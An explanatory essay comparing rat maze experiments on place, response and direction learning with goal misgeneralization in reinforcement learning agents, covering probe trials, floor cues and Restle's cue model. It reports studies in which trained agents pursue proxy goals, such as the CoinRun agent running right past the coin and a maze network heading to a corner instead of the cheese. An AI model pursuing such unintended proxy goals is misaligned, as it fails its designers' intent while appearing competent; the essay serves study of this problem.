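# What maze experiments on animals suggest about goal misgeneralization

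## Why a trained rat and a trained RL agent raise the same question

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. The term dates from 2022, but psychologists had studied a similar problem in rats since the 1940s. They trained rats to run mazes for food and changed one training condition after another to see how each affected what the rats learned.

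A plus-maze has four arms that meet in the middle like a cross. The experimenter always puts the rat at the end of the north arm and the food at the end of the west arm, and after a few dozen trials the rat runs to the food with hardly an error. It may have learned to go west, for example to the arm under the window, or it may just as well have learned to turn right at the junction. A right turn from the north arm leads west, so both rules lead to the food on every trial, and the experimenter cannot tell from the rat's success which one it follows.

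A rat that has learned a *place strategy* goes to where the food was, whatever its starting point, while a rat that has learned a *response strategy* makes the same body turn at the choice point, wherever it leads. A *dual-solution task* is one that both strategies solve equally well. To find out which strategy a rat has acquired, the experimenter needs a *probe trial*, a test in a changed maze where the two strategies lead to different choices. Usually the rat starts from the south arm, so a place strategy takes it left, back to the west arm, and a response strategy takes it right, into the east arm. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews some seventy years of such tests, in which some laboratories found mostly place strategies and others mostly response strategies. A rat using a place strategy steers by *extra-maze cues*, things visible outside the maze such as windows or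 lamps.

The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues at Berkeley listed a third possible rule when they designed their plus-maze experiments in 1946. The rat might prefer paths with a particular mark, such as a pattern of knotholes in the wood. They dropped this rule because earlier work suggested that rats make poor use of marks inside a maze. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a case in which other experimenters initially missed the rule their rats were using. The rats seemed to find their way through a complex maze by subtle differences in wall colour, even though rats have crude colour vision. They were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story rests on a personal communication from the early 1990s, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but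 it shows how different the rule an animal uses can be from the one under study.

Geirhos and colleagues compare the story with a small neural network that they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind but could only guess when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned to use location. Shape would have worked equally well in training, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

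### Reward, policy and proxy goal

The star-and-moon network only sorts pictures. A *reinforcement learning (RL) agent* is a program that, more like the rat, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward, a number the training software gives it after each action. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, which is usually a neural network. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, and pursuing it earns reward in training. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but diverges from the intended goal in other situations.

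The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as "go west" and "turn right" earn the rat the same food.

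*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea precisely. It calls a single situation, such as one maze layout, a level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it cannot discourage pursuit of the proxy. On a *distinguishing* level, pursuing the proxy goal loses reward, so training does discourage it. Every trial that starts from the north arm is non-distinguishing for the rat, and the probe trial from the south is the first distinguishing level it encounters.

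A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose they make up a share α of the training distribution, the reward an agent can collect on any level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses no reward on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Their result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The intuition also applies to the maze, where a rat that always turns right misses one meal in a hundred if one start in a hundred is from the south.

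### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent keeps its skills in changed surroundings but does badly by the intended reward, because it behaves as if it were maximizing a different one. Shah, Varma and colleagues give a broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that covers any learning system. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but behave there in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. By "capable" they mean, provisionally, that a little further tuning would bring out the skill. They do not require the system to represent a goal or have any "desire" to reach it. This matters for the comparison with animals because the term then describes behaviour, which is all that a maze experiment records.

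Both definitions exclude incompetence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. The agent showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. It skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed the new partner, and it was penalised repeatedly.

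Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent learns to do it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct in every training situation, but more than one goal fits it. The plus-maze is a clear example of goal misgeneralization because the food is in the west arm every time.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions as necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because in a narrow one RL algorithms tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail as soon as anything changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. Even when both conditions hold, which goal the agent pursues depends mostly on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and the training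 algorithm to favor some solutions over others. The agent is likely to pursue the proxy if it uses simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often along the way.

The rat in the plus-maze fully meets the condition about the proxy. It is less clear whether it meets the condition about diversity, because its training consists of a single route. If it copes well with a new starting arm, that is presumably because it could already run and find its way before the experiment began. An RL agent that starts from random parameters has no such skills.

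### Agents and devices

The definitions depend on a distinction between behaving capably towards a goal and merely reacting. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to quantify this distinction. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by mechanism and others by beliefs and desires. The paper calls a system a *device* if one describes it by listing which input produces which output, and an *agent* if one describes it by what it optimizes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go well is clearly an agent, even if it only reacts to the position on the board and never looks ahead, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its millions of weights.

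To decide a case, they take the path that a system has followed and compute how probable that path would be under a large family of reactive rules, and how probable under a family of goals pursued with occasional slips. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

A marker that runs in circles for 25 steps is classified as a device, and one that heads straight for a coloured balloon is classified as an agent. A marker that turns whenever it meets a wall is also classified as a device, because the rule "wall in front, turn" predicts everything it does, even though one could say that it wants to avoid walls.

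Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization so that low reward counts only where describing the policy as an agent fits its behaviour better than describing it as a device. They tested this on a small grid maze with one fixed start and one fixed goal. A policy that went to the old goal location after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized the route, and got lost when the start moved, scored 0.07. Both policies behave identically in the original maze, where the score was also 0.9999, so here too the training behaviour alone can't show which policy was learned.

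The test's result depends on which goals and rules the observer lists beforehand. In the grid maze, the only goals listed were squares. If "turn right" had been listed as a goal, a system that always turned right would have fitted it perfectly. Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible list is hard to draw up for anything complex and that the computation soon becomes intractable. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since one can usually interpret a given system as an agent in many different ways. It seems safest to treat the distinction as a matter of which description is more useful.

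### Tolman, Hull and the width of a map

Psychologists had argued over the same distinction in rats. Clark Hull, in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), held that a rat learns habits, which link a stimulus to a response. When a hungry rat turns right at the junction and then eats, the drop in hunger strengthens the link between seeing the junction and turning right, until the sight triggers the turn automatically. Hull advised readers to think of the animal as a self-maintaining robot so that they would not read human thoughts into it. Tolman held that the rat learns how the things around it are related, forms expectations about what leads to what, and combines them into a map it can use to reach the food by a route it has never run. Rats should learn response strategies more readily than place strategies if Hull was right, and the reverse if Tolman was right. Tolman tried to settle the matter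 with the plus-maze but failed. By the late 1950s most researchers had accepted, as Goodman recounts, that either strategy can dominate depending on the conditions of training.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the dispute from maze experiments to the later distinction between goal-directed action and habit, and then to two kinds of RL. Model-based RL uses a learned model of the environment to work out the consequences of possible actions, and corresponds to goal-directed action. Model-free RL relies on how much reward actions have brought in the past, and corresponds to habit. The term "goal-directed" can cause confusion, because research on animal learning uses it for a process inside the animal, while research on goal misgeneralization uses it for a pattern of behaviour. The CoinRun agent learned by a model-free method, so it belongs with Hull's habits, but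 it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.

By 1948 Tolman himself had moved from asking whether rats have maps to asking how wide the maps are. A narrow *strip map* holds little more than the one path from the start to the food. It serves well until something changes. A *comprehensive map* takes in more of the surroundings, so the animal can still find the food from a new starting point or take a short cut. Goodman links strip maps to response strategies and comprehensive maps to place strategies. Tolman named four conditions that favour the narrow kind:

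- a damaged brain
- too few cues in the environment
- too many repetitions of the original path
- motivation or frustration that is too strong

He gave the list as a summary of scattered findings, without the evidence for each item. Anyone who trains an RL agent also has to choose two of the four items, what the agent can observe and how long training lasts. Brain damage and frustration have no obvious counterpart in RL. The list also leaves out variation in the training itself.

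RL researchers have recently begun to ask Tolman's kind of question about their own systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether one can use an agent's *training pipeline*, the sequence of training stages it has gone through, to predict what it will pursue in new environments. They trained their agents in mazes, and a 1972 theory of associative learning in animals partly inspired their predictive model.

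### Where the comparison is loose

The rat's response strategy resembles a simple mechanism more than a wrong goal. A rat that turns right into the empty east arm is not obviously seeking anything there, and one simple rule explains the turn. The CoinRun agent's "go right" looks more like a goal, because the agent has to jump, dodge and climb in a different order on every level to keep moving right.

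An experiment in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) supports this reading. It used *outcome devaluation*, which makes a reward unattractive after training to test whether behaviour depends on its current value. Twenty-four rats learned a task in which they could reach chocolate pellets either by going to a particular place or by making a particular turn. They then took two probe trials from the opposite arm, one after eating their fill of ordinary food and one after eating their fill of the pellets. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. Devaluing the pellets therefore weakened the place strategy but not the turn. Kosaki and colleagues think it unlikely that the sated rats were simply avoiding the place where the pellets had been,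 because the same rats had shown no strong preference for that place when they did want the pellets. In a further experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that place learning depends on, relied on the turn whether or not the food had lost its value.

A choice between a visible cue and a remembered place comes closer to goal misgeneralization. Suppose a lamp has always stood beside the food in the west arm, and the experimenter now moves it to the east arm. The rat can run to the lamp or to the old place, and either way it heads for something. Goodman points out that running to a single cue can also be a habit, so this test does not fully separate goals from habits. The artificial counterpart is a network that Langosco's group trained to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines it in detail. During training,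 the cheese was always in the five-by-five-square region at the top right corner of the maze. In later mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network often went to that corner instead of the cheese.

A rat that runs to the old place may want food as much as ever and be mistaken about where it is, and few people would call that a wrong goal. Researchers can check this with devaluation, which can involve feeding the rat until it is full and then seeing whether it still runs there. The maze network, however, has no equivalent test, because reward reached it only during training, as a signal that adjusted its weights.

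## How probe trials show what was learned

Experimenters have two ways to find out whether rats learn places or turns. One is to set a task that only one strategy solves and count the trials the rats need to learn it. The other is to train the rats on a task that either strategy solves and then give them a probe trial. Tolman's laboratory counted trials in 1946, a laboratory in Texas ran probe trials in 1948, and they reached opposite conclusions.

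### One task for each strategy

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained two groups of rats in a plus-maze, starting each rat from the north arm on some trials and from the south arm on others. For the place group, the food was always in the same arm, say the west, so a rat had to turn right when it came from the north and left when it came from the south. For the response group, a right turn always led to the food, which was in the west arm on trials from the north and in the east arm on trials from the south.

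Half of the trials in each task distinguish turning right from going west. A rat in the place group that always turns right finds food only when it starts from the north, and a rat in the response group that always goes west also finds food only half the time. A rat that stops making errors must therefore have learned something that works from both starting arms.

Training continued until a rat made ten correct choices in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that only three of the eight response rats did this within 72 trials, while every place rat did. *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) adds that the place rats needed eight trials or fewer, presumably not counting the final ten correct ones. A rat choosing arms at random would have about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row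 within 72 trials, so the three successful response rats had almost certainly learned the turn. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish concluded that rats can learn either strategy, but that going to a place is "simpler and more primitive".

This conclusion assumes, as Goodman points out, that whatever an animal learns faster is more natural to it. But the response group may have learned slowly for another reason. A rat that first goes back to where it last ate will make an error whenever the start changes, and it has to give up that strategy before it can succeed by making the same turn each time. The number of trials therefore reflects both what the rats tried first and how hard the turn was to learn. It also doesn't show which strategy a rat learns when both work, which is the situation where goal misgeneralization arises.

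### One task with two solutions

Hugh Blodgett and McCutchan designed the dual-solution task in 1948. Their rats always started from one arm of the maze and found food in another. The surroundings looked the same on every side except for a ten-inch reflecting disc just outside the maze, so a rat could find the food either by using the disc or by making the same turn each time. For the probe trial, Blodgett and McCutchan moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that steered by the disc would now go to the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned the turn would go to the same arm as before. Most of the rats made the old turn, and Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that the disposition to make a response was the stronger one.

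A single movable disc is a poor test of place learning, because running towards one cue can be a habit. Goodman explains that a rat needs several objects at different positions to build a map of the room. So Tolman's view would have gained little support even if every rat had followed the disc.

The rats that did not follow the disc are just as hard to interpret. The maze and the start stayed where they were, so the old turn still led to the old place. A rat that had located the food by a noise in the room, or by anything else the experimenters had overlooked, would have gone to the same arm as a rat that had learned to turn right, and the experimenters would have counted both as response learners. The test could distinguish rats that used the disc from rats that found the food in any other way, but it could not show whether those other rats had learned to turn right.

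Tolman's laboratory had run into a similar problem with a lamp. In another 1946 experiment, which Williams describes, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a single path to food, then blocked it and offered several new paths leading in different directions. The path that led most directly to the food was chosen by 36% of the rats, and the experimenters took this as evidence that the rats knew where the food was. But the only light in the room came from a small bulb just behind the goal box, and critics replied that the rats had run towards the light. Kendler and Gasser did a similar experiment in 1948 with a strong light over the choice point, where it could not mark the goal, and few other visual cues. Only 5.6% of their rats took the shortest path.

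Differences between the rooms make the opposite results from Berkeley and Texas less surprising. The Texas rats had only one disc to go by, while the Berkeley rats had more cues, including their own cages, which stood where they could serve as a landmark. The psychologist Frank Restle pointed this out in a 1957 review and argued that rats use whichever cues are relevant and available, rather than being place learners or response learners by nature.

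Later experimenters kept Blodgett and McCutchan's training but put the maze in a room with many different objects, which they did not move during the probe. Instead, they started the rat from the opposite arm, so the turn it had made in training no longer led to the place where the food had been, whichever feature of the room the rat used to locate the food. In an experiment by Packard and McGaugh (1996), most of the untreated rats went to the old place on their first probe of this kind, after 28 training trials, but the preference changed with further training.

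A rat makes only one choice between two arms in such a probe, so even a rat that chooses at random gets classified as one type of learner. If six rats choose at random, there is about a one in nine chance that at least five of them will go to the old place. A small group can therefore look like place learners by chance.

### Direction as a third candidate

The opposite-arm probe also cannot distinguish learning a place from learning a direction, a problem Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews identified in 1949 when they criticised Tolman's place task. A rat that finds food in the west arm always heads west from the choice point, whether it starts from the north or the south. It may have learned to go to a certain spot in the room or only to head west. Both produce the same behaviour in an ordinary plus-maze because the maze never moves.

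To separate the effects of place, direction and turn, Blodgett and his colleagues moved a T-shaped maze around the room. If the food stays at one spot, it is at the end of the right-hand arm when the maze is to its left, and at the end of the left-hand arm when the maze is to its right. A rat that starts from the same side of the room each time must then use opposite turns and opposite directions to reach the same place. By combining such shifts with rotations, the researchers formed seven groups, each trained with the maze in two positions. The routes to the food in the two positions shared only the place, only the direction or only the turn in three groups, two of these in another three, and all three in the last.

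Whyte reports that the rats for which only the place stayed the same made significantly more errors than any other group. The groups with a constant direction made the fewest. Blodgett and his colleagues concluded that Tolman's rats might have succeeded by learning a direction. Skinner and colleagues found much the same in 2003, when most of the rats that had to learn a place never reached the criterion of 18 correct trials out of 20.

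Rats can learn a place despite these failures. Skinner and colleagues suspected that the rats had not noticed the maze had moved, because the views from its two positions overlapped heavily. They therefore rotated the maze between trials instead of shifting it sideways, which changed what the rat faced at the start. The rats then learned the place as quickly as other rats learned a turn or a direction. Recordings from place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular location, fit this explanation. When experimenters shifted an apparatus by 33 to 120 centimetres, most of the cells kept firing according to the rat's position on the apparatus rather than its position in the room.

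Whyte used four kinds of probe to tell the three candidate strategies apart. The table shows where a rat using each strategy will go in each probe, after it has learned to run from the north arm and turn right to reach food in the west arm.

| Probe | Same place | Same turn (right) | Same direction (west) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the south arm | West arm | East arm | West arm |
| Start from the north arm, with the maze moved west until its east arm ends at the old food location | East arm | West arm | West arm |
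| Start from the south arm, with the maze moved in the same way | East arm | East arm | West arm |
| Maze turned by 90 degrees, so that no open arm leads west | One side arm | The other side arm | Neither |

In the usual opposite-arm probe (top row), place learners and direction learners make the same choice, so a rat that experimenters have labelled a place learner may be a direction learner. Whyte trained 33 rats to swim to a hidden platform in a water-filled T-maze and gave them these probes after 16 and 64 trials. Direction and response strategies were both more common than place strategies.

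The same doubt applies to the water maze that Richard Morris introduced in 1981, which became a standard test of whether rats have a map. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Within a few trials it swims almost straight to the platform from any starting point. Leising and Blaisdell note in *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates* that if experimenters rotate the objects surrounding the pool, the rat searches in a spot rotated to match. This shows that the rat isn't following the platform's smell or a fixed route, but not whether it learned a place or a direction, because rotating the objects rotates both.

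In 2007, Hamilton and colleagues trained rats from several starting points, then removed the platform and shifted the pool so far that the platform's old position in the room lay in the opposite quarter of the pool. The rats swam in the direction that had been right in training and searched at the usual distance from the wall, rather than going to the old position. Hamilton and colleagues inferred that rats take direction from distant objects and distance from the edge of the pool. When they made the walls transparent in a later experiment, the rats preferred the old position in the room, but a follow-up found that this preference soon faded. A rat that appears to have learned a place may therefore have learned a position in the room or a position within the pool, and only moving the pool could distinguish the two.

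### The floor of the maze

When Tolman's group dismissed marks inside the maze as a likely cue, researchers at the University of Michigan had already spent years working with mazes in which rats relied on such a cue. John Shepard had built a maze from a row of units with identical layouts. In each unit a left turn led onward and a right turn led into a blind alley, except in one unit near the end, where the rat had to turn right. If the units really were alike, a rat could recognise the exceptional one only by counting the units it had run through.

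Shepard tested this by starting trained rats at a different unit of the maze from usual. They still turned right in the correct unit, so something in that unit must have distinguished it. *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*, by his student Quin Curtis (1936), describes how Shepard looked for it. He raised the walls so that the rats saw less of the room, moved the whole platform and ran the rats in the dark. He straightened the wall panels, then took them all down, shuffled them and rebuilt the maze. He wiped the alleys with water after each run, and turned the floor squares at the junctions around so that any scent trail would lead the wrong way. He also bent the floor with building jacks. Apart from a few hesitant runs in the dark, the rats were undisturbed. Then he swapped the piece of floor just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece one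 unit earlier. The rats became confused when they reached the swapped pieces, and many turned right one unit too soon.

Shepard suspected that the rats were hearing how their footsteps resonated, because changes beneath the floor upset them more than changes to its surface. He tried felt, cotton batting, strips of lead and pressed wood, but the rats eventually found differences in each.

In 1931 Curtis spread sand an inch and a half deep under an oilcloth cover. This seemed to remove the cue, because the rats ran a fixed number of units wherever he started them. In his dissertation he asked whether the sand had removed the cue or had only made counting easier. To make counting unreliable, he started seven rats two, three or four units before the exceptional unit, in a varied order. A rat that ran a fixed number of units would now be correct on about a third of the runs. On sand covered with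 a rubber sheet, the rats turned right in the exceptional unit on 82% of runs.

Curtis then moved the rubber sheet by one unit, so that the piece that had lain under the exceptional unit lay under the one before it. He connected both units to the food box, so that either choice would be rewarded. The day before, the rats had turned right in the usual unit on 34 of 42 runs. Now they did so on 6, and on 33 they turned right one unit early. This shift is much better evidence that the rats were using the sheet than a general drop in performance would be. Any change to a maze may startle a rat, but only a rat that was using the sheet had reason to move its turn by exactly the distance the sheet had moved.

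Curtis could not get rid of the cue. After he removed the sheet and trained the rats on bare sand, they were still correct on 67% of runs. The figure fell to 53% for another group on sand nine inches deep and to 46% on stretched wire mesh, while rats on smooth concrete reached 87%. The exact differences do not mean much, because different rats ran on some of these floors and a few of the averages leave out animals that had only learned a fixed count. But all eight rats that moved from shallower sand to the nine-inch bed did worse on it.

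Some of Curtis's tests also suggest caution about negative results. Stirring the sand disturbed the rats at first but had no effect when he repeated it later. Curtis thought that the rats might have switched to deeper layers of the floor, or to other cues that they had been using less. To test whether they quickly relearned the floor after each change, he moved the exit one unit along. After three days the rats were still turning in the old unit as often as before, so they were not quick to relearn. An animal that performs well without a cue did not need it that day, but may still have been using it before.

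The physicist Richard Feynman made a version of this episode famous in a 1974 speech at Caltech. In his telling, a Mr Young in 1937 wanted rats to enter the third door along a corridor from wherever they started, but they kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor, then found that the rats could tell the doors apart by the sound of the floor. He solved the problem by putting the corridor on sand. Feynman said that later psychologists ignored his work.

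*Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, an online essay on the story's source, finds no experiment by anyone called Young that fits, and identifies the work of Shepard and Curtis as the probable origin. A 1935 textbook describes that work, Curtis later spent some time at Cornell, where Feynman taught from 1945 to 1950, and Feynman visited Michigan in the late 1940s. But no document shows how he heard of the work or where the name Young came from. The results were also less clear-cut than the story suggests. The rats on sand and oilcloth in 1931 did behave as Feynman says, but Curtis's later rats got some information from every floor he tried. Shepard conjectured that sound played a role. Curtis wrote that his own results neither supported nor opposed this, and proposed vibrating the floor as a test.

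Feynman was largely right that the work had little influence, but Shepard shared responsibility for this with other psychologists. He published a one-page account in 1929 and no full one until 1959, when he had it printed himself after a journal editor turned it down. The editor thought psychologists had long known about floor cues.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, which separated "get the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from other goals that lead to the end of the level. In training, the coin was always beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to a tall wall that faces left.

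Rats have run past their reward in much the same way. Leising and Blaisdell describe how Carr and Watson (1908) trained rats thoroughly in a straight alley with food at the far end, then halved its length and put the food in front of the new end. The rats ignored the food and ran into the wall. This result counts against the idea that they had learned to run to the food, but it fits their having learned either to run a set distance or to run until something stopped them.

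Langosco and colleagues tested whether the wall was the agent's goal by making it permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right. This clearly favours "move right" over "move to the wall". However, in training the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it had never had to do anything after arriving. A policy that had learned to approach the wall but not to stop there might also have run through it.

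The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The two were trained together, with the critic's estimates guiding the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and that the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor moved right regardless. Behaviour alone could not have revealed this mismatch, and behaviour is all that researchers can observe by watching a rat run.

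The researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often, so the coin must have had some influence on where the agent went, even though it had always been at the end of the level in training. Without this baseline, one might have concluded from the agent's usual behaviour that it ignored the coin entirely.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the agent's behavior, and say that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that goal misgeneralization happens, but predicting what the agent will do in yet another kind of level requires knowing which proxy it learned.

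### What a sound probe requires

The experimenter has to list the candidate strategies before the test and work out which choice each would produce, because a probe cannot separate two strategies that produce the same choice. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to separate, but one probe can separate several pairs, so fewer probes may be enough. The probes in the top two rows of the table above are enough to separate place, turn and direction. A rat that follows the place goes west and then east, one that follows the turn goes east and then west, and one that follows the direction goes west both times. A rat that goes east both times either changed strategy between the probes or is following a rule not on the list.

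Adding the floor to the list of possible cues changes what some familiar probes can show. Goodman treats turning a T-maze by 180 degrees as equivalent to using a new starting arm in a plus-maze, and the two are equivalent for separating place from response. But the floor turns with the T-maze, so a right turn still leads over the same boards, and a rat that follows the floor looks like a response learner. In a plus-maze that isn't moved, those boards stay in their old place, so the same rat looks like a place learner. The experimenter can separate the floor from both place and response by exchanging the arms of the maze, as Shepard exchanged his floor pieces. Olton and Samuelson (1976) used a maze with arms radiating from a central platform. They ruled out odour trails and small differences between arms, and found that their rats were using objects in the room. Their result holds for that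 maze and training, so each new apparatus needs its own check.

Moving a suspected cue is a better control than removing it, because the experimenter can then predict where the behaviour should occur if it depends on that cue. In CoinRun, one could put a copy of the end wall halfway along a level, with a gap to pass through, and see whether the agent stops there. Such checks are easier to run on an artificial agent than on a rat, because the agent's network can be kept fixed during testing so that every probe tests the same policy. Curtis's rats, by contrast, changed what they relied on as he tested them.

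## Which cues are available and how noticeable they are

A probe trial shows which cues an animal relied on, but only after training. To predict this beforehand, an experimenter would look first at the room, because the contrast between the Berkeley and Texas rooms recurs across the plus-maze studies of the 1940s and 1950s. Goodman sorts these studies by their surroundings. When rats could see many different objects from the maze, they learned place tasks faster than response tasks, and after dual-solution training most of them went to the old place. When they could see little or nothing outside the maze, they learned response tasks faster and mostly repeated the old turn. Tolman had named too few cues as one cause of narrow maps, so the pattern fits his account of maps better than his claim that place learning is the more primitive kind.

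The division is rough. Goodman lists seven studies favouring place learning and five favouring response learning, with Blodgett and McCutchan's on both lists. The seven place studies also include the 1949 experiment with the moving T-maze, in which place was the hardest thing to learn. "Place learning" here therefore means steering by something in the room, which may be only a direction. The laboratories also differed in many ways besides what the animals could see, and whether a room counted as rich or bare was a matter of judgement.

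An experiment by Chang and Gold (2004) is better evidence because it changed the cues deliberately. Goodman reports that rats learned a response task more slowly when there were extra visual cues around the maze, even though these cues gave no information about which way to turn. Goodman suggests that the cues helped the rats form a map, which drew them back to wherever they had last found food, the same error that may have slowed Tolman's response group.

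Even in a response task, though, room cues may help a rat. Pych, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *Acetylcholine release in the hippocampus and striatum during place and response training*, trained rats on such a task in cue-rich or cue-poor surroundings and measured the release of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the hippocampus. Release rose in both conditions but declined again during training in the cue-poor one. Rats with high levels at the start learned quickly in the cue-rich surroundings and slowly in the cue-poor ones. Pych and colleagues infer that the hippocampus helps with a response task when room cues offer a way to solve it. A rat could use those cues to learn two places instead of one turn, going west when it starts from the north and east when it starts from the south. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a rat can master a response task without learning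 a turn.

### Restle's model

Restle generalized this pattern in a 1957 review, arguing that the importance of each kind of cue depends on how much relevant stimulation it provides and on what the animal can sense. He called further attempts to settle the controversy "fruitless", and few new studies on the question appeared over the next decade.

The rule rested on a mathematical theory that Restle published in 1955. His student Trabasso sets it out step by step in *A Test of the Hypothesis of Additivity-of-Cues in a Two-Choice Discrimination Learning* (1959). The theory treats everything the animal could respond to as a set of cues. A cue is *relevant* if the animal can use it to predict where the reward is, and *irrelevant* if it has no consistent relation to the reward. At any time each cue favours one of the two choices, and the probability of a choice is the share of active cues that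 favour it. During training, relevant cues come to favour the correct choice, while irrelevant cues stop affecting behaviour, a process Restle called *adaptation*.

Both processes run at the same rate. On each trial, a fraction θ of the relevant cues that do not yet favour the correct choice switch to it, and the same fraction of the remaining irrelevant cues drop out. Restle's main simplifying assumption is that θ equals the proportion of relevant cues in the problem:

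θ = r / (r + i)

Here r is the number of relevant cues and i is the number of irrelevant ones. An experimenter can therefore speed up learning by adding relevant cues or removing irrelevant ones.

If the animal starts at chance and always finds the reward behind the correct choice, its probability of choosing correctly on trial n is

p(n) = 1 − ½(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ / (θ + (1 − θ)ⁿ).

The fraction on the right is the probability of an error. Its denominator is the share of cues still active on trial n: all the relevant cues, θ, plus the irrelevant cues that have not yet dropped out, (1 − θ)ⁿ. Its numerator is the share of cues that are active and favour the wrong choice. The whole formula gives the probability of a correct choice, which is one half on the first trial and approaches 1 with further trials.

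An example with invented numbers shows how the model reproduces the pattern. Suppose a rat gets 4 cues from its own turning movements and 4 others, such as noises from the corridor, that never predict the food. A rich room adds 12 cues to location, while a bare room adds only 2. Only the room cues are relevant in the place task, and only the turning cues are relevant in the response task.

| Room and task | Relevant cues | Irrelevant cues | θ | First trial with at least a 90% chance of a correct choice |
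|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich room, place task | 12 | 8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Rich room, response task | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Bare room, place task | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Bare room, response task | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The rat learns the place task faster in the rich room and the response task faster in the bare one. The model also predicts Chang and Gold's result. With ten additional room cues, the rat learns the response task by trial 15 instead of trial 6, because it has more irrelevant cues to discard.

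In a dual-solution task, the room cues and the turning cues are all relevant, so in the rich room θ is 16/20, or 0.8, the sum of the rates for the two separate tasks. Restle called this the additivity of cues. The model also predicts the rat's choice in a probe trial, when it starts from the opposite arm. After long training only the relevant cues are still active. In the rich room, 12 of these favour the old place and 4 the old turn, so the rat should go to the old place 75% of the time. In the bare room, 2 favour the place and 4 the turn, so it should go there 33% of the time.

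### Where the cue counts come from

Experimenters cannot count cues directly, so Trabasso uses the *measure* of a set of cues, a weight that corresponds to its importance in controlling behaviour. This makes it easy to reason in a circle. If an experimenter infers from fast place learning that the room cues had a large weight, that weight cannot then explain why the rats learned the place quickly. Restle applied the additive rule to T-maze results from Blodgett's group, Galanter and Shaw, and Scharlock, but Trabasso points out that he did so after the fact, using data collected for other purposes.

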